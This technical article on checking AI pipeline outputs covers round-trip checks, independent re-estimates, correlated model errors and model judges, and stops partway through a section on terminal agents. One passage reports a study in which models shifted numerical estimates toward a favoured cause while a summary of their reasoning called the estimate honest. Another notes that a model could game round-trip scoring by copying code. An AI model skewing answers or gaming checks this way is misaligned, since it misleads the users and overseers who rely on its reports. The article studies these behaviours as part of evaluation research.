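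Let f be the correct calculation, f* the faulty one that the pipeline performs, and g the return step. The check compares g(f*(x)) with x. If g reverses f, the two match only when f*(x) = f(x), so a match means the answer is right. But if g reverses f*, they match for every x, however wrong the answer is. Passing the check therefore shows that the two directions are consistent with each other, which is evidence for the answer only if the return direction is correct.

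Heng's steel beam came back as 1.016 m only because two of the agents used different values for the inch. If both had used 25 mm, the beam would have come back as exactly 1 m, even though the length in inches would still have been wrong.

The forward and return steps should not share a model, a prompt or a convention. A model that misreads a phrase once is likely to misread it again. Two different models can make the same mistake if both prompts contain the same ambiguous line, such as "consumption: 18 kWh", or if both use the same conversion table. For numbers, the best return step is code that takes its inputs, with their units, from the original question.

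A return step can also pass without using the answer. The model may reply 18 whatever total it receives, because that is roughly what electric cars consume, or it may copy the original figure if that is in its input. The return call should therefore not have access to the value it has to recover. Running the call a few times with the answer removed also helps, because if it still recovers the right value, the return step is not testing the answer.

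### From code to a description and back

This control comes from research on code. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, wanted to rate models without paying people to write test questions. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask a model to describe a piece of code in at most 128 characters.
2. Delete the code and put the description in its place.
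3. Ask the model to write the missing code.
4. Run the program's unit tests, which are small tests of its behaviour.

The new code counts as equal to the original if it passes the tests, since it may look different and still do the same job. On each of two benchmarks, seven models' round-trip scores correlated at 0.96 with their scores on the usual human-written questions. This is good evidence that round trips can rank models, but weaker evidence that they can judge a single output, because an average can be informative even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

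As a control, Allamanis and colleagues replaced the model's description with an uninformative instruction to implement the code. The descriptions clearly helped DeepSeekCoder-33B, which restored 40.2% of the functions with them and about 10% without. PaLM 2-S, a weaker model, restored 8.3% with descriptions and 8.5% without.

They deliberately used the same model in both directions, because otherwise one model's poor descriptions would have lowered another model's score. This makes sense for rating models, but a pipeline aims to find wrong answers, so it should accept some extra false alarms in exchange for a return step that does not repeat the mistake. They also warn that a model could get a perfect score for no work by copying the code into its description and then copying it back.

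Lossless compression is a stricter test because the restored text must be identical to the original. In *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) gave 15 models the code of four compression algorithms and asked them to work out the results of both compression and decompression without running it. In some tasks, the models saw only the code for the opposite direction and had to invert it.

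Maveli and colleagues report that models often succeed at encoding and decoding separately but fail the combined round trip. The simplest of the four algorithms they tested replaces a run such as "aaaa" with the letter and a count. QwQ-32B, the best model overall, encoded 57.6% of the inputs correctly with this algorithm and decoded 53.2%. Huffman coding gives frequent characters shorter codes, and no model produced a correct Huffman encoding even with five attempts per problem.

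Self-revision did not repair these failures. On one of the algorithms, arithmetic coding, the models criticised their own drafts and rewrote them if they found a fault. The first round of revision helped, but the second added little. The procedure even stopped as soon as an answer was correct, which a real pipeline could not do without already knowing the answer.

Training QwQ-32B on worked examples brought uneven gains. With five attempts, the trained model solved 78.6% of the arithmetic encoding problems but only 30.8% of the decoding problems, and it still solved none of the Huffman encoding problems. The training sets had fewer than 100 examples per algorithm.

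The models in this study have between 1 and 33 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about today's largest models. Code can compress and restore a file perfectly, so a pipeline should use code for such work instead of having a model do it directly.

### Editing documents and undoing the edits

Most office documents have no unit tests. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces DELEGATE-52, a Microsoft Research benchmark that measures how well models preserve documents in 52 professional domains, from accounting to music notation. Every task is a pair of instructions, an edit and its reverse. For example, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back in date order. Each instruction is given in a new session, so the model cannot remember the original.

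Laban and colleagues ran 19 models through ten round trips per set of documents, varying the edits. The table shows how closely the restored documents matched the originals, as a percentage.

| Model | After 1 round trip | After 10 round trips |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 |
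| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 |

The best three models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. A model counted as ready for a domain if it still scored at least 98% at the end. Python was the only domain where most models were ready (17 of the 19). Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready in 11 domains. Newer models have probably improved on this, since only 16 months separate GPT-4o from GPT-5.4.

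Sudden drops of at least 10 points in a single round trip accounted for about 80% of the total loss. The strongest models tended to corrupt content instead of deleting it, so a check on document length would miss most of their errors. A pipeline that makes several edits should compare the document with the original after each round trip, before the next edit builds on the damage.

In a smaller test, GPT-5.4 scored 66.9% after ten round trips with varied edits but 87.1% when it repeated the same edit each time. A check that always uses the same edit would therefore underestimate the damage from varied edits.

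A model can score high after a poor edit, because a ledger that has barely changed is easy to restore. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review a sample of the steps, and it judged that the models had attempted nearly 94% of them at least in part but had only partially carried out 16.7%. Those partial edits may have inflated the scores because they were easier to reverse.

The method also tests only the round trip as a whole. When the restored ledger is wrong, the error could come from the split or the merge. If it came from the merge, the split files may be correct, and the failed check would be a false alarm for a pipeline that delivers those files. The merge can also undo an error in the split and so hide it. This should be rare if errors are random, but it is less rare when both steps follow the same wrong convention. Code can remove some of this uncertainty by checking the split files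 directly, for instance by confirming that every transaction appears in exactly one of them.

### Deciding whether two documents are equal

Laban and colleagues wrote a separate comparison program for each domain. The one for recipes extracts the ingredients, steps and tips and compares them item by item. It treats 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter as equal but heavily penalises a change from 200 g to 800 g.

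They then tested whether general similarity scores could replace these programs. The candidates included measures of overlapping text, comparisons of embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and a model judge, GPT-5.4. On the hard cases, where the restored document was within 20% of the original's length, GPT-5.4 did best, but its rank correlation with the purpose-built scores was only 0.474, which explains about 22% of the variance. Over all cases, the correlation was 0.634, or about 40% of the variance, largely because any method can spot a document that has lost half its text.

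The text measures penalized harmless changes too heavily, while the embeddings and model judges gave overly high scores to documents that looked right but contained serious errors. The purpose-built programs also have faults, which must explain part of the disagreement. But in a sanity check, missing serious errors is worse than penalizing harmless changes, so a pipeline that repeatedly handles one kind of document should have its own comparison program.

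### Between plain language and formal logic

Round trips also help when a model translates ordinary language into a formal language that software can check. Lean, a widely used proof assistant, can check that a proof is valid, but not whether the formal statement matches the one in the textbook.

*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026) looked for mismatches in three large collections of mathematics that AI systems had translated into Lean. One model translated each Lean statement back into English without seeing the original. A second model, from a different family to make shared blind spots less likely, then judged whether the new English statement implied the original one. For comparison, a model also compared the Lean code directly with the original English. The table's last column is calculated from the two mismatch rates.

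| Collection | Mismatches found by round trip | Mismatches found by direct comparison | Agreement between the two methods | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath | 40% | 42% | 73% | 52% |
| M2F | 26% | 25% | 75% | 62% |
| RepoProver | 19% | 18% | 78% | 70% |

Between a fifth and two fifths of these statements may have the wrong meaning, even though all of them had passed Lean's own checks. In one case, the textbook makes a claim about matrices of any size, but the Lean version proves it only for sizes 1 to 7.

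The two methods give nearly the same overall rates, but they often disagree about individual statements. For RepoProver, they agree only 8 percentage points more often than expected by chance. The round trip is therefore better at estimating how many statements are wrong than at identifying which ones. The English text for M2F was mostly the AI system's own description, so that row largely measures the system's consistency with its own output.

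Many of the mismatches arose because the Lean version covered only part of the textbook statement. Comparing the texts clause by clause should make such gaps easier to find. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) takes this approach for statements about programs, and cautions that a successful round trip does not always mean the forward translation was correct.

A solver can replace the model judge if both statements being compared are formal. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, did this with 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A model translated each rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again, and a solver tested whether the two logical versions were equivalent. At first, the versions matched for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of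 law.

When the two versions differed, a model identified the faulty step and the system redid it. With GPT-5.2 in every role, this raised the share of equivalent wildlife rules to 78.9%. When Claude Opus 4.6 identified the faulty step and GPT-5.2 did the rest, the share rose to 94.7%. This result fits the advice to use different models but does not prove it. The prompt instructed the model to examine the steps in order, and GPT-5.2 picked the first step as the faulty one in most cases. On the traffic rules, a prompt that did not set an order cut the share of cases in which GPT-5.2 picked the first step from 84% to 9%.

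The solver compares the two logical versions exactly, but it doesn't check either against the original text. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version made from it and the second logical version will lack that condition too, and the solver will correctly find the two wrong formulas equivalent. Comparing the original text with the new English version would reveal the omission, but that requires a model judge. Amrollahi and colleagues ran this comparison separately with a small language model, which flagged about 16% of the rules that had passed the solver and 29% of those that had not. The model is unreliable on legal text, so the 16% is only a rough estimate of what the solver missed.

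Automatic proof also fails on some correct translations. In *ITPEval*, Wu, George and Anandkumar (2026) had models translate statements from other formal languages into Lean, then searched for proofs that each translation was equivalent to a reference version. They found proofs for 174 of the 322 translations that Lean accepted. The other 148 may have a different meaning, or the search may have been too limited, so a pipeline should treat such cases as unresolved.

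The latest models make far fewer translation errors, so a larger share of rejections are false alarms. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) used model judges to compare English statements directly with their Lean versions. For an agent built on GPT-5.2, human reviewers confirmed 54 of 67 rejections as real errors. For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found real errors in only 4 of 54 rejections, although Claude Opus 5.5 was reviewing some of its own translations. A round trip that relies on a model judge probably has the same problem, so anyone who upgrades a pipeline's translator should measure the judge's false-alarm rate again.

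## Re-estimating the answer by an independent route

A re-estimate answers the same question by a different route, so it can reveal errors in the formula that a round-trip check would not. In the electricity example, someone could add up the electricity that home and public chargers recorded during the year. Suppose the total is 2.1 TWh. This figure does not use the estimates of car numbers, distance or consumption, so a mistake in any of them would leave it unchanged.

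### Comparing the two answers

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the second route, its data and the cutoff before the pipeline produces its answer.
2. Make the re-estimate without access to that answer.
3. Compare the two answers on the logarithmic scale.
4. Flag the pipeline's answer if the difference is large compared with the usual difference.

The test for the last two steps is

z = |log₁₀(a/b)| / s

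where a is the pipeline's answer, b is the re-estimate, and s is the typical error of the comparison in orders of magnitude. If the errors are normally distributed, a cutoff of z = 2 flags about 5% of correct answers. The table compares each total with the 2.1 TWh from the charging records, first for a rough re-estimate that is typically off by a factor of 2 (s = 0.3) and then for a precise one that is typically off by 7% (s = 0.03).

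| Answer | Total | Ratio to 2.1 TWh | z at s = 0.3 | z at s = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.16 TWh | 1.03 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Fault A | 216 TWh | 103 | 6.7 | 67 |
| Fault B | 2.42 TWh | 1.15 | 0.21 | 2.1 |
| Fault C | 2.70 TWh | 1.29 | 0.36 | 3.6 |

A rough re-estimate is enough to detect fault A, but fault C requires a precise one. Fault B exceeds the cutoff partly by luck, because the figure from the records is slightly below the correct total. If that figure had been 2.2 TWh, z would have been 1.4 and fault B would have passed the check.

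The value of s should come from past questions for which someone has verified the correct answer. Given pairs of correct answers and re-estimates, the code below measures how far apart the two usually are.

```python
from math import log10
from statistics import mean, stdev

def z_score(answer, estimate, past):
    # past: (correct answer, re-estimate) for earlier questions
    ratios = [log10(a / b) for a, b in past]
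    return abs(log10(answer / estimate) - mean(ratios)) / stdev(ratios)
```

Subtracting the mean removes any constant difference between the two routes. For example, charging records measure electricity at the socket, so they are always somewhat higher than a total measured at the battery. A few huge errors can inflate the standard deviation, so with enough past questions it is safer to set the cutoff at the 95th percentile of the past differences, as with balances. The logarithm requires positive numbers, so a quantity that can be negative, like profit, needs a different scale.

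Like a broken relation, a large z does not identify which of the two answers is wrong. Choosing between them takes further evidence.

### Why the second route comes first

A re-estimate, like a bound, tends to fit the original answer if whoever makes it has already seen that answer, because most estimates multiply several uncertain figures that are easy to adjust.

Language models make this kind of adjustment too. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt asked for the most accurate estimate possible, but it also described a bet in which an estimate on one side of a threshold would send a donation to a good cause, and one on the other side to a bad cause. The threshold was the model's own median answer without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would give an estimate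 on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates on the good side about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%.

In one run, the good cause required an answer below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then revised this to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million. A summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest. The shift from 54 to 36 million is 0.18 orders of magnitude, nearly twice the size of fault C, so a re-estimate that drifted this far towards the pipeline's answer would hide the fault completely.

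The bias may be weaker in a pipeline that only shows the model the first answer, because there is no bet to give the model a reason to prefer one side. Betley and colleagues did not test this case. Still, hiding the first answer has no downside, and their results suggest that instructing a model to be accurate is not enough.

### How well language models estimate

Many questions have no data comparable to charging records, and the easiest way to re-estimate the answer is to ask a language model. The usefulness of that estimate depends on how large the model's error usually is.

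The largest study of this, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), collected 2.51 million answers from 15 small open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered 529 Fermi problems, which people can usually answer only by rough estimation. Depending on the model, a single answer was within a factor of about 3 of the correct value for 12 to 34% of the questions, and off by more than a factor of 100 for 30 to 63%. A check that flagged any answer more than a factor of 100 away from such an estimate would therefore flag 30 to 63% of correct answers.

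All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. The median crossing point, where overestimates gave way to underestimates, was 10^6.3, or about 2 million. The error grew by 0.21 to 0.48 orders of magnitude, depending on the model, for each order of magnitude away from that point. For a true answer of 10 billion, which is 3.7 orders above the crossing point, the estimate would be 6 to 60 times too low.

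The pull may depend on the size of the number rather than the quantity it represents. If so, the same model would tend to guess too low when asked for the cars' electricity in kWh (2.16 billion) and too high when asked for it in TWh (2.16). Nobody seems to have tested this, but asking in both units is an easy way to check whether a particular model has the problem.

These results do not directly apply to the strongest models. The study's four largest models had only 15 to 72 billion parameters, and Fortuna and Bertalanič switched off extended reasoning and limited each answer to 1,024 tokens.

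Sentinel's *REALFP* (2026) reports an unnamed frontier model's results from May 2026 on 557 questions from the same benchmark. An exact answer scores 1, and each order of magnitude of error lowers the score by a third of a point. The median score was 0.737, which corresponds to an error of 0.79 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 6, compared with a factor of 72 for the small models. Even so, fewer than half of the frontier model's answers were correct to the order of magnitude. It did worst on questions with answers below 1 and next worst on those with answers above a billion.

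Some of the reference answers are wrong, as Sentinel warns, so the model is probably better than its score. In an audit, Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a wrong reference answer. Even if all of those answers were wrong, they would explain only a small part of the error.

If errors are normally distributed, a median error of 0.79 orders of magnitude implies s = 1.2. Fault A, an answer a hundred times too large, would then have a z of 1.7 and pass the check.

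Strong models do much better on more familiar quantities. In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, Brenne and Meske (2026) asked three models five Fermi questions 30 times each. The table shows the median answers.

| Question | Reference answer | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly income worldwide | $11,428 | $14,000 | $14,200 | $12,000 |
| Cost of rebuilding New York's subway | $450 billion | $900 billion | $1,050 billion | $278 billion |
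| Restaurant spending per person | $2,796 | $3,250 | $2,825 | $2,100 |
| Petrol a car uses in its lifetime | 19,200 litres | 25,000 litres | 20,000 litres | 37,500 litres |
| Units of blood donated per day | 40,700 | 34,500 | 40,000 | 75,000 |

Every median is within a factor of 2.4 of the reference answer, and the typical error is about 0.18 orders of magnitude. At s = 0.18, z is 11 for fault A and 0.6 for fault C. A strong model's guess about a familiar quantity can therefore replace the rough re-estimate, but not the precise one.

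Five questions are too few to determine how good these models are. The gap between s = 0.18 and s = 1.2 is mostly due to differences in the questions, so a pipeline has to measure s on questions like its own. The ranges that models state around their estimates are much too narrow to use instead.

### The part of the error that repeats

An obvious way to improve a model's estimate is to ask many times and average. This works only if the errors differ from one answer to the next. Fortuna and Bertalanič therefore split the error of each answer, measured in orders of magnitude, into three parts:

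error = overall bias + shared error on this question + random error of this answer

The overall bias is the same for all questions. The shared error differs between questions but is the same each time the model answers a given question. For example, a model that believes cars travel 15,000 km a year will make roughly the same error each time someone asks how much electricity cars use. Only the random error changes from answer to answer.

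Let A be the variance of the shared error across questions and B the average variance of the random error. The correlation between the errors of two answers to the same question is

r = A / (A + B)

Averaging N answers reduces the random variance to B/N but leaves A as it was. The effective number of answers is the number of fully independent answers whose average would be equally good:

effective number = (A + B) / (A + B/N) = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

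The median model in the study had r = 0.906, so 30 of its answers are worth 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 1.1 independent answers. No number of answers can be worth more than 1/r, which also rounds to 1.1. The table shows how quickly extra answers stop helping at different values of r. The value 0.591 is the correlation Fortuna and Bertalanič measured between single answers from different models.

| Correlation between errors | 2 answers | 5 answers | 30 answers | Unlimited answers |
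|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.906 (same model) | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.591 (different models) | 1.26 | 1.49 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 4.41 | 5 |
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 30 | No limit |

Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% for the model that gained most. If the answers to each question had scattered around the right value, the reduction would have been 74 to 79%.

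Letting the models discuss their answers did not help either. In teams of five, each model saw its teammates' answers and revised its own twice. The spread within a typical team fell by 93%, from 0.211 to 0.014 orders of magnitude. By the end, for 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five answers were identical on half or more of the questions. But the standard deviation of the shared error was 2.64 orders of magnitude both before and after the debate. The total error fell by 2.1%, with fifteen answers generated per question instead of one, and models that revised alone improved at least as much.

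Close agreement between agents after a discussion is no evidence that their answer is right. A pipeline that uses several agents as a check should record each agent's answer before the agents see one another's.

Raising the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, more than quadrupled the spread between answers but changed the error of a team of ten by at most about 1%.

Stronger models seem to gain more from averaging. Brenne and Meske also asked their three models to extrapolate three sets of company figures, for a total of 24 combinations of model and question. Averaging 30 answers reduced the percentage error by a median of about 18%. One likely reason is that a model with a smaller shared error has relatively more random error to remove. However, the two studies measured error differently.

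The gains were also very uneven. For one share price, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 30 answers with a median of $145 and a standard deviation of under $7, but the correct price was $184.63. Averaging did not help because every answer was too low. Someone who didn't know the correct price would have seen 30 similar answers as strong confirmation.

Shared error also distorts the z test. If two answers each have a typical error of 0.1 orders of magnitude and the errors are independent, the two typically differ by √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14. If the errors are correlated at 0.9, the typical difference is only 0.045. Each answer is still typically off by 26%, but the two are usually within about 11% of each other.

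### When different models agree

Using a second model should help, since different companies train their models separately, but how much it helps depends on whether the models' errors differ in direction. In Brenne and Meske, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro overestimated the cost of the subway, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 underestimated it. Pooling ten answers from each model gave an average that was 72% off, compared with 126% for GPT-5 alone, 403% for Gemini and 41% for Claude. On the petrol question, all three models guessed too high, so their errors didn't cancel. The pooled average was 42% off, compared with 13% for Gemini alone.

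Larger studies have found that different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two sets of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models picked the same wrong option when both were wrong.

| Question set | Models | Same wrong option | Expected if wrong options were picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
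| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, but more accurate models also tended to share errors even across companies. The random baseline is rather low because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract independent models too. The low baseline hardly matters for a sanity check, which misses a shared error whether it comes from similar training or a misleading question.

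Agreement is much weaker evidence when the two systems share errors. Suppose a pipeline and a second model are each right 90% of the time, and the pipeline releases its answer only when the two agree. If their errors are independent and they pick among three wrong options at random, only 0.4% of released answers are wrong. Suppose instead that the second model is wrong on half of the questions the pipeline gets wrong, and that when both are wrong they agree 60% of the time, as on Helm. Then 3.4% of released answers are wrong, about eight times the share with independent errors.

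Kim and colleagues used older models, but studies of newer ones found similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), six frontier models judged which of two replies was better. Their errors had a correlation of 0.44, so the six were worth about 1.9 independent judges. The correlation was about the same between frontier models from different providers (0.42) as among Gemini models (0.40). *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 15 frontier models in one pool were wrong on 16 of 480 questions, so no vote among them could have produced the right answer to those questions. That is far more shared failures than the correlations between pairs would predict.

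For forecasts, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, which makes the three equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, though these come from a different study and probably from different questions. Some correlation is unavoidable because an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but this affects people too, so it does not explain the whole gap.

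*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested whether agreement among a model's repeated answers indicates that they are correct. In a graduate course, 53 participants put each of their assigned questions to GPT-4.1 family models 50 times, collecting 265,000 answers in total. On four-option, graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The majority answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, so high agreement was barely informative.

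Agreement was more useful for weaker or more careful set-ups. When GPT-4.1 mini had to reason step by step, 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. The pattern was similar in a smaller test of Claude models, where Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with itself more than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, but 36% of Opus's high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% of Sonnet's.

Ding also checked whether GPT-4.1 and the Claude models made the same mistakes. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Given how often each model chose each letter, chance would produce about 5 matches. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on 6 of the 12 questions they both got wrong, which could be chance. The samples are small, and some of the reference answers may be wrong, which would make two correct models appear to share an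 error.

All of these studies except the one on forecasting used questions with a few fixed options, which makes wrong answers more likely to match by chance. Two wrong numbers are less likely to match exactly, but a re-estimate only has to land near the wrong answer to seem to confirm it. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that numerical errors on the same question had a correlation of about 0.65 between models, even with methods that limit the influence of extreme values. Errors were not clearly more alike between models from the same family than between other models.

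A pipeline's designers can still choose a second model that fails on different questions. The best way to find one is to run both models on past questions with known answers and count how often both fail on the same question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) describes an indirect method for when there are too few such questions. Tieman and Markou collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and compressed the answers of two models together. If the texts share patterns, the combined compressed file is only slightly larger than the compressed file for one model alone. After correcting for how often each character occurs, they used the result to measure how different the two models are.

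The measure predicted shared failures on ten other sets of questions. On a scale where 0 is chance, shared wrong answers fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different ones. Comparing the meanings of the answers did not predict shared failures, which were almost as common in the most different pairs as in the most similar ones (0.139 and 0.141). The relationship is weak for individual pairs, and even the most different models failed together more often than chance. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing models this way makes a system more reliable.

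A smaller open model might be a better second opinion than another frontier model. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, frontier models' errors had a correlation of 0.44 with one another but only 0.07 with open models' errors on the same set of replies. The open models made more errors, though, so they would raise more false alarms.

A less accurate second model can still be useful for detecting errors if it goes wrong on different questions. Accuracy matters most when the goal is to improve the estimate instead. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 4,928 mixtures of models, and none was significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model.

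### Ranking the sources of independence

The best re-estimates share as little as possible with the pipeline. The second route can use, from best to worst, different data, a different method, a different model or just a repeated query. The table shows what each would find in the electricity example.

| Second route | Example | Fault A | Fault B | Fault C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different data | Add up the charging records | Found | Found about a third of the time, if the records are precise | Usually found, if the records are precise |
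| Different method | Multiply the national figures in code, without regions | Found | Found | Missed |
| Different model | Run the same steps with another model | Found unless it misreads the unit too | Missed if code adds up the regions | Missed if it looks up the same distance |
| Repeated query | Run the same pipeline again | Found only if the misreading is occasional | Found only if the double count is occasional | Found only if the wrong distance is occasional |

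Different data come first because they are the only source here that reliably exposes a wrong fact. Engelhardt's list for physics students puts a different method first. That makes sense for simulations, where the inputs are usually given and most mistakes are in the calculation, but a pipeline that looks up its own inputs can also get those inputs wrong.

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) found that estimates from six frontier models were about as informative as five samples from the real data. Suppose the standard deviation of yearly distance across cars is half the average. The average of five randomly chosen odometer readings would then have a typical error of 22%, too large to detect fault C. With 400 readings, the error would be 2.5%, and a distance 25% too high would stand out clearly.

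Re-estimating an answer by a different method catches errors in the calculation, as long as the second method does not reuse the faulty step. It helps much less if the same model supplies the facts for both methods. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each model in a team of five a different template for breaking down the problem. The error fell by 4.6%, but this may be chance, since they tested several changes at once.

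They also had models list the factors of an estimate and let software multiply them. This raised the share of answers that were off by more than a factor of 100 from 52% to 67%. A direct guess tends to stay within a plausible range, but the product of several bad guesses can fall far outside it, even when the arithmetic is exact. Software should still do the multiplication when the factors come from reliable sources.

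Using a different model ranks third because models share many errors and the second model often reads the same web page as the first model. Repeating the query ranks last because it reproduces every systematic error, though it is useful for measuring how much the pipeline's answers vary at random.

Data that look different may also have a common origin. A statistics office could have calculated its published figure for the electricity used by electric cars by multiplying the number of cars by an assumed distance and consumption. If it also assumed 15,000 km, its figure would be 2.70 TWh and would match fault C exactly. Readers should therefore check whether a published figure was measured before relying on it.

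## Asking a language model whether the final answer is right

Several studies in 2023 and 2024 found that language models did not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites a 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues for this limit. Since then, reasoning models have learned to check their work while they solve a problem, and agents can run programs to test it. The best models have found errors in answers that experts wrote.

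A model judge is the nearest substitute for an expert's overall impression. It needs no bound, balance or second data source, and it can respond to anything that looks odd. But its behaviour is hard to predict. A rule that rejects totals above 60 TWh always catches fault A, whereas someone has to measure how often a judge catches it, and that rate can change with the model, the prompt and the kind of question.

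### What a judge adds

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, from Sudoku and school mathematics to graduate-level science questions. They rated each judge by its verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of all answers. If a is the share of answers that are correct, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

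verifier gain = a(1 − f) / [a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − d)] − a

If a pipeline is right 90% of the time and a judge rejects 60% of its wrong answers and 5% of its correct ones, then 95.5% of the answers the judge accepts are correct, a gain of 5.5 percentage points. The same judge would produce a gain of 20 points for a pipeline that is right half the time, but only 1.1 points for one that is right 98% of the time.

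A judge's own accuracy is a poor measure of its usefulness. A judge that accepts every answer judges 90% of this pipeline's answers correctly, but its verifier gain is zero.

Verifier gain estimates how much a pipeline would improve if it kept generating new answers until the judge accepted one. Lu and colleagues tried this with 144 solver-judge pairs, and the estimate became more accurate as they raised the limit from three attempts to ten. The estimate is still approximate, partly because hard questions use up more of the attempts.

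Gains were smallest when a model judged its own answers and largest when it judged answers from a different model family. Models that were better solvers were no better at improving their own answers, but they were better at improving answers from other families.

Lu and colleagues suggest that a second check adds little for strong reasoning models because they already check their work while solving. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

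A model can write a phrase like "wait" without then checking anything. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), an analysis of how reasoning models work through problems, supports the explanation more directly. The models checked recent steps about 19 times per solution and the final answer about 6 times. Checks on recent steps often corrected errors before they affected the answer, while most checks on the final answer only restated it.

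Bias is another likely cause. The judge accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions were more similar to its own. The two explanations fit together because the errors that remain after a model checks its own work are mostly ones it cannot detect, and a similar model will often miss them too.

Gains were also larger for mathematics and logic puzzles than for factual questions. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving it, but checking an answer about how far people drive takes the same knowledge as answering the question. A judge without access to data is therefore unlikely to catch a wrong distance that a pipeline has looked up.

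The models in this study have at most 72 billion parameters and are no longer current, so the gains may be a different size with newer models.

### Letting a model revise its own answer

A model can make answers worse if it revises the ones it flags, but not if it only flags them. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, using eight models and six sets of reasoning problems. Each model judged its own answer after every attempt. If it judged the answer wrong, it looked for the first faulty step and tried again from the step before it.

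The table compares a single judgment per round with three ways of combining nine judgments. The last two columns give the share of initially correct answers that the revisions made wrong and the share of initially wrong answers that they corrected.

| When the model revises | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct answers broken | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single judgment is "wrong" | 68.3% | 33.1% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
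| Any of nine is "wrong" | 94.6% | 69.1% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| Most of nine are "wrong" | 70.2% | 30.1% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| All nine are "wrong" | 34.7% | 5.4% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

With a single judgment, the model flagged 68.3% of wrong answers but accepted only 66.9% of right ones. If the same rates held for a pipeline that is right on 900 of 1,000 questions, the revisions would break 98 correct answers and fix 6 wrong ones. The revisions still broke more answers than they fixed under every voting rule. The model also became worse at recognising correct answers in later rounds.

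Judging which solutions were wrong was a bigger problem than fixing them. When Samanta and colleagues used the true answers to decide which solutions needed revision, the same procedure raised accuracy by 20 to 40%.

They also found that a simple safeguard is to return to the first answer unless the model ends by accepting a revision. When the model judged an answer wrong but then could not find a faulty step, the procedure had made 51% of the initially correct answers wrong. When it ran out of attempts, that figure was 77%. When the model accepted the final version, the figure was only 2.5%, and the procedure had fixed 6.4% of the initially wrong answers. With the safeguard, revision did more good than harm in nearly every round. A pipeline that lets a model revise should therefore always save the original answer.

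### Checking with tools

Agents that can run programs benefit much more from checking their own work. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents on 89 command-line tasks. For each run, they reconstructed the agent's first complete solution, ran the official tests on it and compared the result with the agent's own verdict.

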